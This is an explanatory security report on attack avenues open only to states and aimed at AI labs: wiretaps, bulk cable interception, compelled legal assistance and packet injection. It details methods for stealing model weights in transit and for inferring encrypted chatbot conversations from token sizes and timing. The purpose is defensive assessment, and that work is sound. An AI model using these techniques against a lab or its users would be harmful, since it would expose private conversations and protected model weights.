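# Attack avenues available only to states and how AI lab security assessments can account for them

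## What a state can do that a hired tester cannot

AI labs pay specialists to attack them and find weaknesses in their defences, but some attacks are beyond what any paid specialist can try. A government can order a telephone company to copy a customer's traffic and keep the order secret. It can also tap the cables that carry traffic between countries, use a mathematical discovery that its codebreakers never published, or influence an encryption standard so that it contains a flaw. These are state-only avenues, meaning attacks that need legal authority, network position, secret knowledge or influence over standards that normally only a government has. A lab can therefore do well in every test it buys and still know very little about its exposure to them.

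### What a lab has to protect

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the very large file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights as a lab's crown jewels because they condense everything that went into the training. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate it uses, running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a lab can watch for a transfer that big or physically limit the bandwidth of the connection.

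Defenders have no such advantage with research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that some of the most valuable ones fit into a few sentences and could escape through an overheard phone call. A stolen idea can also be reused. A thief who had learned the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers before anyone published it could have improved every model they trained afterwards, provided they had the computers and engineers to use it. A wiretap on a lab's calls and messages might capture a training method in an afternoon, but it would capture weights only if the lab sent them over the tapped line.

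The list also includes user traffic, meaning the questions people send to a model and the answers they get back. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, counts a lab's inputs and outputs among its critical assets because attackers can poison a model through its inputs and train an imitation on its outputs. The last item is keys, which give access to the rest. Encryption keys unlock stored weights and private traffic, and signing keys let a lab's machines check that software came from the lab. Under the draft standard, machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights run only code that the lab has tested and signed, so an intruder with a stolen signing key could pass off their own program as approved.

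### Where consent ends

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a client's systems with the client's permission and report how they did it. A red team exercise is usually broader. The team imitates a particular kind of attacker, may target staff and buildings as well as computers, and often works without the defenders' knowledge. Before either begins, the two sides write down rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards agency, defines as detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. Attacking is only one way to assess security. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes testing (running a system and comparing what it does with what it should do), examination (reading designs, logs and settings) and interviewing. Consent restricts testing much more than examination or interviewing.

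A penetration test is a crime without permission, and a client can give permission only for what it owns. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide for working testers called the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), tells testers to establish first who owns every target, including mail servers and firewalls, since many companies hand these to contractors. It warns of a tester who breaks into a machine and learns afterwards that it belonged to a hospital or a government agency. Clients who use an outside host cannot give permission on its behalf, because "they do not speak for their third party providers". A cloud company has to agree for itself because it stores many customers' data on the same disks. Internet providers also have their own terms. The law of the country where a server is located applies too, and PTES makes each tester personally responsible for checking that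 law.

An AI lab depends on many such outsiders. Its cloud host may well allow a test of the machines the lab rents, but has no reason to extend that permission to its own control systems, on which every other customer relies. A backbone carrier moves the traffic of millions of people who have no connection to the lab. An attack on a certificate authority, which vouches for websites' encryption keys, would endanger every site it vouches for. Nobody could consent to an attack on a standards body on behalf of all the users affected, since a weakened standard would reach every product that follows it.

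Two kinds of law limit what a hired tester can do. Computer misuse law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, forbids entering a computer without authorisation. Wiretap law, such as the US Wiretap Act or Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, forbids intercepting communications in transit without consent or lawful authority. Governments write exceptions for themselves. *Nobody But Us* (2017), Ben Buchanan's Hoover Institution paper on American signals intelligence, describes one such exception, Section 702 of a 2008 surveillance statute, which requires American companies to hand over the communications of foreign intelligence targets. Foreign spies have no such exception in the victim's country, but their own state protects them. A hired tester has neither a legal exception nor a state's protection.

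### The encryption terms

Many state-only avenues end in an attempt to read encrypted data, so some background on cryptography is needed. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), is fast enough for bulk data. The difficulty is getting the same key to the sender and the recipient. Enigma operators in the Second World War took their keys from codebooks, and anyone who captured a codebook could read the messages.

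Public-key encryption removes the need for a codebook. Each party generates a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Because this method is slow, two machines generally use public-key mathematics only to agree on a new symmetric key, a process called key exchange.

The classic version is Diffie-Hellman. Two machines agree openly on a prime number, say 29, and a base, say 2. The first picks a secret number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ on division by 29, which is 3. The second picks 12 and sends the remainder of 2¹², which is 7. The first machine then raises 7 to the power 5, the second raises 3 to the power 12, and both get the remainder 16, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7 but neither secret number. With numbers this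 small, the eavesdropper could try every possibility, but with a prime hundreds of digits long, the search takes an enormous amount of computing. The security of the exchange depends both on the difficulty of that search and on the secret numbers being unpredictable. If an attacker can predict the output of the random number generator that picks them, a longer prime doesn't help.

Key exchange alone does not verify who is at the other end of a connection. An attacker between a user and a lab could run a separate exchange with each and read everything that passes. Digital signatures prevent this. The holder of a private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain internet address. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures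 they accept. When a user opens a lab's website, the browser checks the certificate, completes a key exchange and switches to a symmetric cipher such as AES. Someone monitoring the connection can still see which machines are communicating, when, and roughly how much data they exchange.

### What keeps an avenue exclusive

Legal authority requires the least skill. A state can order a company to hand over data it holds, often while requiring the company to keep the order secret. The reach of this compelled assistance depends on where the company does business. Buchanan judged that Russia and China almost certainly could not get from American firms what the US government can. A state's position in the network depends on geography and history. Traffic between South American countries often ran through Miami because old pricing practices made the detour cheap, and a government with access to the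 cables there could collect it without sending anyone to South America.

Secret knowledge includes software flaws unknown to the maker and unpublished mathematical methods. *Nobody but us*, a 2014 mailing-list post by Dave Aitel, gives some more unusual examples. An agency might have the only software that can interpret an obscure protocol, or a hard-to-write attack program that works for the two weeks between the maker learning of a flaw and customers installing the fix. The public record understates this category. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

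Fewer states can influence technical standards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) became sole editor of the specification for a random number generator and put a back door in the generator. This worked because companies trusted American certification. Buchanan observes that they would not have trusted Russian or Iranian approval in the same way.

Cost is the weakest of the five barriers. According to one estimate in Buchanan's paper, a machine that could break one widely shared Diffie-Hellman prime a year would cost several hundred million dollars, which a large technology company could also pay. But a budget figure can also understate a state's advantage. States build such tools once and use them many times, so, as RAND argues, one more attack costs them far less than it would cost an outsider starting from scratch.

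### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence calls an advantage of this sort NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Friends and enemies now use the same operating systems, phones and ciphers, so a hole left open to spy on one side also exposes the other. In Buchanan's account, the NOBUS approach was to secure communications against every kind of interception except those so hard or inaccessible that only the United States could carry them out. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, felt no duty to have a weakness in encryption fixed if exploiting it still took "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". Applying this test requires guessing how much computing power rivals have, which is also secret.

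The guess that nobody else will use such a weakness has publicly proved wrong at least twice. In 2008 somebody, probably the NSA, altered the software of the network equipment maker Juniper so that it relied on the back-doored random number generator. Four years later an unknown party took over the back door by replacing the generator's numerical constants with its own. The NSA also reportedly used ETERNALBLUE, a program that exploited a flaw in Windows, for five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published the program. Although Microsoft had issued a fix, other hackers rebuilt the program, infected hundreds of thousands of computers and forced shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service.

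Jake Williams, a former NSA operator, thought the Juniper case ended the NOBUS argument. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had already objected more generally that good and bad people alike can use a back door, according to eWeek's *Encryption Backdoor Debate Heats Up With Juniper Breach Discovery*. Buchanan also thought the NOBUS era was ending quickly, mainly because adversaries had improved and strong encryption had spread, but in 2017 he saw no evidence that Russia or China had built secret bulk collection inside the networks of the United States and its closest allies. Geography and law change more slowly than software, but the access they give a state can still be stolen. Intruders have broken into the interception systems that carriers maintain for official orders.

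AI is making secret knowledge less valuable. After Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws, the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, forecasts in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* that average criminals will soon have abilities that once took a state's resources, if they do not already. The same may happen with codebreaking. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported fear among intelligence officials that China could steal such work.

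It matters to a lab's assessors whether a leaked advantage becomes available to testers or only to other attackers. Once ETERNALBLUE was public, any tester could run it against a consenting client, and the same is true of a flaw that a tester's own AI model rediscovers. Leaks don't give testers the access that states get through cables and legal orders. A rival state or criminal gang that breaks into a carrier's interception system gains a new way to attack the lab, but the tester still lacks the carrier's consent. An avenue can therefore stop being NOBUS, and even stop being exclusive to states, and remain untestable.

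### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorted attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should withstand operations in the capacity with the same number. The definitions below use the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical cases | What the matching level means |
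|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insider threats |
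| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

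The wording is weaker in the last row, which says "could plausibly be claimed to" instead of "can likely". RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 both include "access to state resources such as legal cover, interception of communication infrastructure, and more". RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so even a lab that aims only for SL4 has to plan for wiretaps and attackers with legal cover. OC5 adds expertise ahead of the public state of the art and access built up over decades.

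Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five categories of attacker but give research ideas a separate set of security levels, so a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Neither set distinguishes between attacking states. RAND mostly assumes a foreign government working by stealth, and warns that labs will find their weights significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A government may need only a legal order, rather than a billion-dollar operation, to get the weights from a lab or cloud host in its own jurisdiction.

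## Bulk interception of network traffic

In bulk interception, an agency copies the traffic on a shared network link and filters the copy, instead of tapping one person's line. Copying doesn't alter the packets or change how the lab's machines behave, so the lab's intrusion alarms have nothing to detect. An AI company's exposed links run between its users and its servers, between its offices and its cloud hosts, and between the data centres where it trains and stores models.

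### From the fibre to the analyst

Long-distance traffic travels as pulses of light through glass fibres, and the fibres meet in relatively few buildings. Undersea cables come ashore at landing stations, networks pass traffic to one another at internet exchanges, and carriers run large switching centres. If the owner of one of these buildings cooperates, willingly or under compulsion, an agency can access the traffic of millions of people without digging up a cable.

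The agency then copies the light with a splitter, a small unpowered glass device that diverts part of the signal into a second fibre. Taking a tenth of the light weakens the original signal by about half a decibel, which receivers normally tolerate. Mark Klein, a former technician at the American carrier AT&T, gave the best-known public description of this method in 2006. He said splitters in the company's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco copied the light on AT&T's links to other networks and fed the copy into a locked room that only technicians cleared by the NSA could enter.

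Turning copied light back into messages takes a lot of equipment. One fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths, each a separate stream of data. The collector has to separate the wavelengths, sort the packets and join them into emails, page views or files. Networks often send a request by one route and the reply by another, so a single tap may catch only one side of an exchange.

Most of the traffic on a cable is useless to an agency, so filtering starts by discarding whole types of traffic. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran a system named Tempora on cables that land in Britain. The Guardian described it in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. Tempora first discarded bulky, low-value traffic such as peer-to-peer downloads, which reduced the volume by about 30%. It then searched the rest for selectors, which are search terms such as email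 addresses and phone numbers. GCHQ had chosen about 40,000 selectors and the NSA another 31,000.

Tempora's buffer held the content of communications for three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) for 30, so an analyst who learned of a new email address on Wednesday could still read emails sent from it on Monday. Agencies move the material they select to long-term databases, where analysts can search it for months or years, and new traffic overwrites the rest.

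By 2011, GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 links of 10 gigabits per second and could process at least 46 of them at once. Two hundred such links running at capacity carry about 21.6 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), close to the Guardian's figure of 21. Three days of that traffic would total about 65 petabytes, but GCHQ kept less because it could not process every link at once and discarded much of what it did process.

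When the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British bulk interception in 2021, it reasoned that the intrusion on privacy grows with each stage of the process and is greatest when an analyst reads the message. An AI lab should assess the stages differently, because if the traffic contains its model weights, it has lost them once the copy is stored, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

### Upstream and the errors of filtering

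The best official account of such a system is a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US watchdog, on Upstream, the NSA's collection from the American internet backbone with the compelled help of carriers under Section 702. Equipment first filters out traffic that appears to be purely domestic, then keeps only what contains a selector. Selectors must be specific identifiers, such as email addresses, and may not be keywords. The board declined to call the programme bulk collection because the government keeps only the matches. Critics focused on the earlier step, in which equipment scans everybody's traffic to find those matches. A lab's traffic is exposed to that scan, and only the choice of selectors protects it from being kept.

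In 2011 the NSA had to tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, that the filters worked less well than the judges had believed. The agency was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 9% of them through Upstream and most of the rest from internet service providers. Upstream collected "transactions", bundles of packets that might contain one email or many, and it took any transaction in which a selector appeared anywhere.

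Address filters could not reliably remove domestic traffic either. An email usually travels in several legs, for example from the sender's computer to a mail company and from there to another company. The packets on each leg need to carry only the addresses of its two endpoints. A tap may therefore intercept packets that show only the addresses of two mail servers, one of them abroad, even though both correspondents are in the United States.

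To find out how much domestic traffic it had collected, the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million or so that Upstream had acquired in the first half of 2011. About a tenth of the sample, 5,081, were bundles of several communications, and ten of those bundles included at least one communication between people who were all in the United States. The court concluded that the NSA was acquiring between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing domestic messages each year, and perhaps as many as 46,000 single domestic messages as well. It could not find that the agency's rules for handling bundles satisfied the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

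In 2017, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a selector. The number of people it targeted under Section 702 kept rising, from 89,138 in 2013 to 246,073 in 2022, according to the oversight board's first report and its second, from 2023. These numbers cover all of Section 702, not just Upstream. The court's findings are more useful to an assessor because they show that an agency with full legal access to the cables struggled to determine what its own equipment had collected. Even a lab that nobody is targeting can't be sure that a collector hasn't stored its traffic.

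### MUSCULAR and the private link

MUSCULAR, a joint NSA and GCHQ operation, is the closest documented precedent for a tap on an AI lab's own network. Google and Yahoo kept copies of their users' data in several countries and moved them between data centres over fibre they owned or leased. Both companies encrypted many of their connections with users, but much of the traffic on the private links was unencrypted. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the two agencies were copying entire data flows from these links at an interception point outside the United States.

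GCHQ held the copied traffic in a buffer that could store three to five days of data. NSA software then unpacked the companies' internal data formats and filtered the contents. In one 30-day period around the end of 2012, the operation sent 181,280,466 new records to the NSA's headquarters. A diagram in one presentation marked the server at the edge of Google's network where encryption ended.

Google began encrypting the links between its data centres in 2012 and sped up the work after the first Snowden reports in June 2013. A Google engineer wrote in November that all the traffic shown in the leaked slides was now encrypted, and that this had ruined the agencies' work to understand it. In March 2014 Google announced that it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres, and Yahoo finished encrypting its links at about the same time.

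The agencies could collect the traffic without breaking any encryption or entering either company's servers because the companies had assumed that fibre reserved for one customer was private. Even a flawless penetration test of Google's servers in 2012 could have left that assumption untested, but a reviewer with a network diagram could have questioned it in an afternoon.

### Frankfurt

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts traffic at DE-CIX in Frankfurt, one of the world's largest internet exchanges. From 2009 it ordered the exchange's operator to provide copies of traffic from selected lines. The operator sued, arguing that the orders also captured domestic German communications, and lost at the Federal Administrative Court in 2018. An AI lab that uses the exchange, directly or through another network, has no say in whether its traffic is copied.

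The courts have since been stricter about what the BND may do with the traffic. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad, so parliament had to rewrite the BND's powers. The same court later gave the government until the end of 2026 to repair the rules for intercepting traffic between Germany and other countries. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) gives this deadline as one reason for a large reform of German intelligence law. The Bundestag passed the reform on 13 November 2026 by 309 votes to 190, according to *Bundestag beschließt Nachrichtendienstreform* (2026).

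Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, objected that the draft bill introduced six-month storage of communications content and dropped a limit on the volume of traffic that the BND may collect. *Es reicht nicht aus nur Informationen zu beschaffen* (2026), an interview published on the website of the Christian Democrat politician Thorsten Frei, defends the storage on the grounds that partner services keep data for even longer than the six to twelve months the government wanted. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the minister responsible for the BND also promised to strengthen oversight by moving it to an independent control council. Reporter ohne Grenzen thought the council was too weakly equipped for the job.

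Six months is about 60 times as long as Tempora kept content. An agency with a six-month buffer can learn about a new model from the news and then search traffic from the months when the lab was training it, whereas a three-day buffer would require the agency to take an interest in the lab within days of collecting its traffic.

### What encryption took away

When Snowden's documents appeared, a tap on a large cable still yielded a lot of readable text. But by early 2017, more than half of the pages loaded in Firefox came over encrypted connections, and most web traffic is now encrypted. Equipment at the tap cannot read an encrypted message, so it can no longer search the contents for a selector such as an email address.

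Even when traffic is encrypted, the collector can see the addresses, timing and size of every packet, and can usually read the site's name when a web connection opens. From an AI company's traffic, the collector can learn which organisations use its service, how heavily and at what hours. The collector can also store the encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

Agencies can respond to encryption by collecting data where it is readable, as they did with MUSCULAR. They can also serve a legal order on the company that holds the decrypted data, which takes less engineering. Encryption has therefore made a cable tap less useful on its own, but more useful to an agency that has a key or expects to get one.

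### Forty seconds of weights

Suppose a lab sends 2 terabytes of model weights from one data centre to another over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the entire model passes any point on the fibre in 40 seconds, or slightly longer with packet headers and pauses.

The collector could easily store the file, which fits on one ordinary hard disk and would have taken up about 0.003% of the 65 petabytes that Tempora's links could carry in three days. Capturing the traffic fast enough is harder, since this single link carries as much as 40 of the links GCHQ was tapping in 2011. Picking out the weights is harder still, because they contain no email addresses and a filter that discards bulky downloads would discard them. The collector needs to know beforehand which fibre or network addresses belong to the lab, and then has to keep all of their traffic.

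If the lab sends the model file without encryption, the collector gets the model. The software may split the file across many parallel connections, and gaps in the capture would damage the copy, but the collector can wait for the next transfer. Model files also commonly list the name and shape of each layer, which helps a thief run the model. When several sites train one model together, the link between them also carries updates, which a thief with one full copy could in principle use to keep it current.

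With link encryption, a device at each end of the fibre encrypts everything that enters it, usually with AES, so the collector gets 2 terabytes of data that nobody outside the intelligence agencies is known to be able to read. The size and timing of transfers can still reveal information. A 2-terabyte burst suggests a model with about a trillion parameters, assuming the common format of two bytes each, and a similar burst every few hours suggests that a training run is saving its progress. Encryptors that fill the line with a constant stream of data hide these patterns. A tap on the cable between the encryptor and the servers still collects unencrypted data.

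The outcome also depends on how the two encryptors got their key. If they agreed on it over the same fibre using public-key mathematics, a collector who stored both that exchange and the 40 seconds of ciphertext could decrypt the traffic later without breaking AES. This attack, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", could follow a mathematical breakthrough or the discovery that the device's random numbers were predictable. If trusted staff carried the key to both sites by hand, the recording contains no public-key exchange to attack, and the collector would have to steal the key. A model decrypted years later may be obsolete, but a stored conversation about somebody's health or a planned merger can do harm for much longer.

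### The links between AI training sites

Companies already train models across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, across multiple data centres, according to its 2023 technical report. Sending weights and updates between buildings is thus a normal part of frontier training.

Most public information about encryption on these links comes from the cloud companies' general policies. Google says in its documentation that it encrypts data whenever the data leaves physical boundaries that Google or its agents control. Microsoft says it encrypts traffic between its data centres using MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between neighbouring pieces of network equipment. A lab that rents capacity from either company therefore probably gets encrypted fibre by default, which is a great improvement on 2012.

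MACsec protects one hop at a time, so the traffic is readable inside every switch that forwards it. An assessor would therefore also need to know who can enter the buildings that house those switches, how the lab's link obtains its keys, and whether the lab adds a second layer of encryption that its cloud host cannot remove. The policies do not establish any of this, and labs have published little about the last two. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard calls for two encryptors in series from different suppliers, but they leave open whether even that can secure a long-distance link against a state.

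### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

Links to users have their own weakness, which comes from how chatbots deliver text. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and most services send each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. Common forms of encryption hide the text but add only a small constant to its length. If each packet carries one token, an eavesdropper who cannot read the answer can still subtract this constant to find the number of characters in each token, for example 4, 5, 3, 1 and 6.

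Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues turned such sequences back into sentences in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). Because millions of grammatical sentences may fit one sequence, they trained a language model to guess the most likely one, gave it the preceding sentences as context, and tuned it on the style of the chatbot under attack. It helped that chatbots repeat stock phrases. They accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%, and they demonstrated the attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, responded by adding a random amount of filler to each token in its own AI products.

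Other services were already sending tokens in groups, which hides the individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing the text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, put each version to each of 28 commercial models 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic and tested them on phrasings that the classifiers had never seen.

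Each classifier's score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags), with 100% being perfect. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models in the results table, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. Conversations with models from Google and Amazon were harder to classify, with scores between 71% and 84%.

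A state watching a cable would find a far smaller share of conversations on its target topic than this, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 5% to 20%, and for eight of these it was still 100% at a recall of 50%. An agency would therefore miss many of the people it was looking for but hardly ever flag the wrong person.

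The researchers rightly advise caution about that projection. For four models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce that drop. A score of 100% therefore appears to mean no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size, which is compatible with a true rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, an agency searching 10,000 ordinary conversations for each conversation on the target topic would get ten false alarms, and with 20% recall it would flag 50 innocent conversations for every correct hit. The leak is real, but the experiment was too small to settle whether it makes mass surveillance of a rare topic feasible.

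A state would probably do better than two researchers. When McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations with one model, accuracy kept rising with the amount of training data. Such data is easy to collect, since anyone with an account can query the service and record the traffic. An agency can also watch the same user for months and act only after several suspicious conversations.

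The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. The main fix is the random filler that Cloudflare had already adopted. In tests of the available defences it helped only moderately, as did the alternatives:

| Defence | How it works | Classifier's score before | Score after |
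|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds filler of random length to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes fake packets with real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The batching and injection figures come from a model on which the defences worked unusually poorly. For most other models, batches of five or more removed most of the risk. Injection typically doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding had probably reduced the danger from current attack techniques below a practical level, but thought better techniques might reverse this.

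*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month earlier, describes a more ambitious attack. It examined seven common ways of building a chatbot service and found full defences in only one. Large vendors padded the traffic of their own chat websites, but most companies that build on those vendors' models could not easily do the same. The attacker first uses the target service as an ordinary customer and builds a library of conversations with their traffic patterns. Given a victim's traffic, the software finds the most similar patterns in the library, and language models then write and refine a conversation that would fit. On medical and legal services, the attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in a conversation. A reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. These fields are narrow and their questions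 predictable, so the method should do worse on open-ended conversation.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) also covers agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps. It uses 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and 2,838 jobs done by teams of agents. From packet sizes and timing, the study's classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and put the user's request into one of six categories with 76.7% accuracy. It recognised which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect the task from a single agent's traffic. An observer might therefore learn whether a company's agents are fixing software or reviewing contracts. However, the study used small open models on the researchers' own server and did not test the commercial providers' 2025 fixes. The classifier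 also chose from a short list of possible models and tasks, which an observer of real traffic would not have.

All these attacks require the attacker to observe traffic somewhere on the network path. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI agents on company computers, adds that the observer has to train separate classifiers for each agent and provider, gets only a probable answer, and cannot tell which program or person on a machine produced the traffic. A state that already taps the right cable has met the hardest requirement, and the others take patience and ordinary computing.

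A private tester can also meet these conditions if the lab supplies the traffic. The Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or have published their code, and a lab can copy the encrypted packets at the edge of its own network, where it sees every connection that a tap further out would see. The tester needs the packet sizes and times, plus a note from the lab of which conversations were on the chosen topic, and never has to read a user's words. The lab could also measure what McDonald and Bar Or had to extrapolate. If a classifier raised no false alarms in about 30,000 ordinary conversations, the tester could be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000. Large services handle that many conversations in minutes. The lab could repeat the test whenever it changed the way it streams answers, without asking any carrier for permission.

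## Altering traffic from inside the network

A passive tap gives an agency a copy of the traffic while the original arrives unchanged. If the agency can also put its own packets on the network, it can answer a request while posing as the server, replace a software download with another file, or cut a connection. This is riskier than passive tapping, because the forged packets reach the victim's machine and somebody may record them. But the agency can then break into a computer instead of waiting for useful data to leave it.

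How much an attacker can change depends on their position in the network. A man-on-the-side can see the traffic and send forged packets but cannot block or delay the real ones, so the forged reply has to reach the user first. A man-in-the-middle controls equipment that the traffic passes through and can drop, delay or rewrite any of it.

### Racing the server

QUANTUM is the NSA's family of man-on-the-side tools, known from the Snowden documents. *Deep dive into QUANTUM INSERT* (2015), from the Dutch security company Fox-IT, explains the best-known of these tools, which the NSA has had since 2005. A monitor on the network path looks for a web request from a chosen person, whom it recognises by something like a tracking cookie. The monitor takes from the request the addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers that any reply has to match, and passes them to another machine, the shooter, which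 sends a reply in the web server's name. Usually this reply redirects the browser to a server that exploits a flaw in the browser. If the shooter's reply arrives before the real server's, the user's computer accepts it and ignores the real one as a duplicate.

Whether the forged reply reaches the user before the real one depends on distance. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a web server 6,000 kilometres away needs at least 60 milliseconds to answer. A monitor and shooter 1,000 kilometres from the user could answer in 10 milliseconds, which leaves 50 to recognise the target and build the forgery. If the website keeps copies of its pages in the user's own city, the attacker has almost no time.

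Other QUANTUM tools block web pages, forge answers from the domain name system (DNS, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses), or corrupt files during download. The NSA and GCHQ reportedly used the insert technique successfully (CIO, *Fox-IT releases answer to NSA's 'Quantum Insert' attack*, 2015).

Fox-IT's engineers rebuilt the attack with three virtual machines and then ran it over the internet. One of the harder parts was finding a provider that let them send packets under a false address. A hired tester could do the same on a client's network, but would lack the NSA's ability to watch cables around the world for one person's cookie.

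The attack leaves evidence because the real reply still arrives, so the victim receives two packets with the same sequence number but different contents. A counter in each packet, which every router reduces by one, also usually shows that the forged packet crossed fewer routers. Fox-IT published detectors that look for such pairs, but warned that an attacker could evade them, for example by forging a packet that closes the connection so that the detector stops monitoring it. In real traffic, Fox-IT mostly found network appliances that inject packets to block adverts and other content. A lab that runs such a detector can therefore expect many harmless alarms.

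### The Great Cannon

In March 2015 a flood of web requests hit GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get round Chinese censorship, and then its pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The requests came from the browsers of ordinary people outside China. *China's Great Cannon* (2015), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced them to a man-in-the-middle system on the links into China. When someone abroad opened a page that loaded an advert or a visitor counter from the Chinese company Baidu, the system sometimes discarded the request and returned a script that made the browser attack GreatFire.

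The researchers sent such requests themselves. Three of their four test addresses received the malicious script in reply to 526 of 30,000 requests, or 1.75%, and the fourth never did. No genuine reply followed a forged one. When they sent the same request again over the same connection, Baidu answered normally. It would not have done so if it had received the first copy, so something on the path had removed that copy. China's censorship system, the Great Firewall, can only inject packets, not remove them.

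The researchers located the Great Cannon by limiting how many routers each packet could cross. It was on the same link as the Great Firewall in the networks of two Chinese carriers. Forged packets from both systems also had the same odd pattern in their router counters. This is good evidence of a government operation, since a criminal would be unlikely to have equipment beside the state's censorship system at two companies.

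The attack on GitHub was crude, but Citizen Lab pointed out that a simple change of settings would let the operator select victims by their own IP addresses and send them malware. Citizen Lab had not seen this happen. The method would work only on unencrypted connections, which have become much rarer since 2015.

### Getting past the certificate

On an encrypted connection, the browser checks the website's certificate, so a state that wants to impersonate the website needs a false certificate that the victim's computer will accept.

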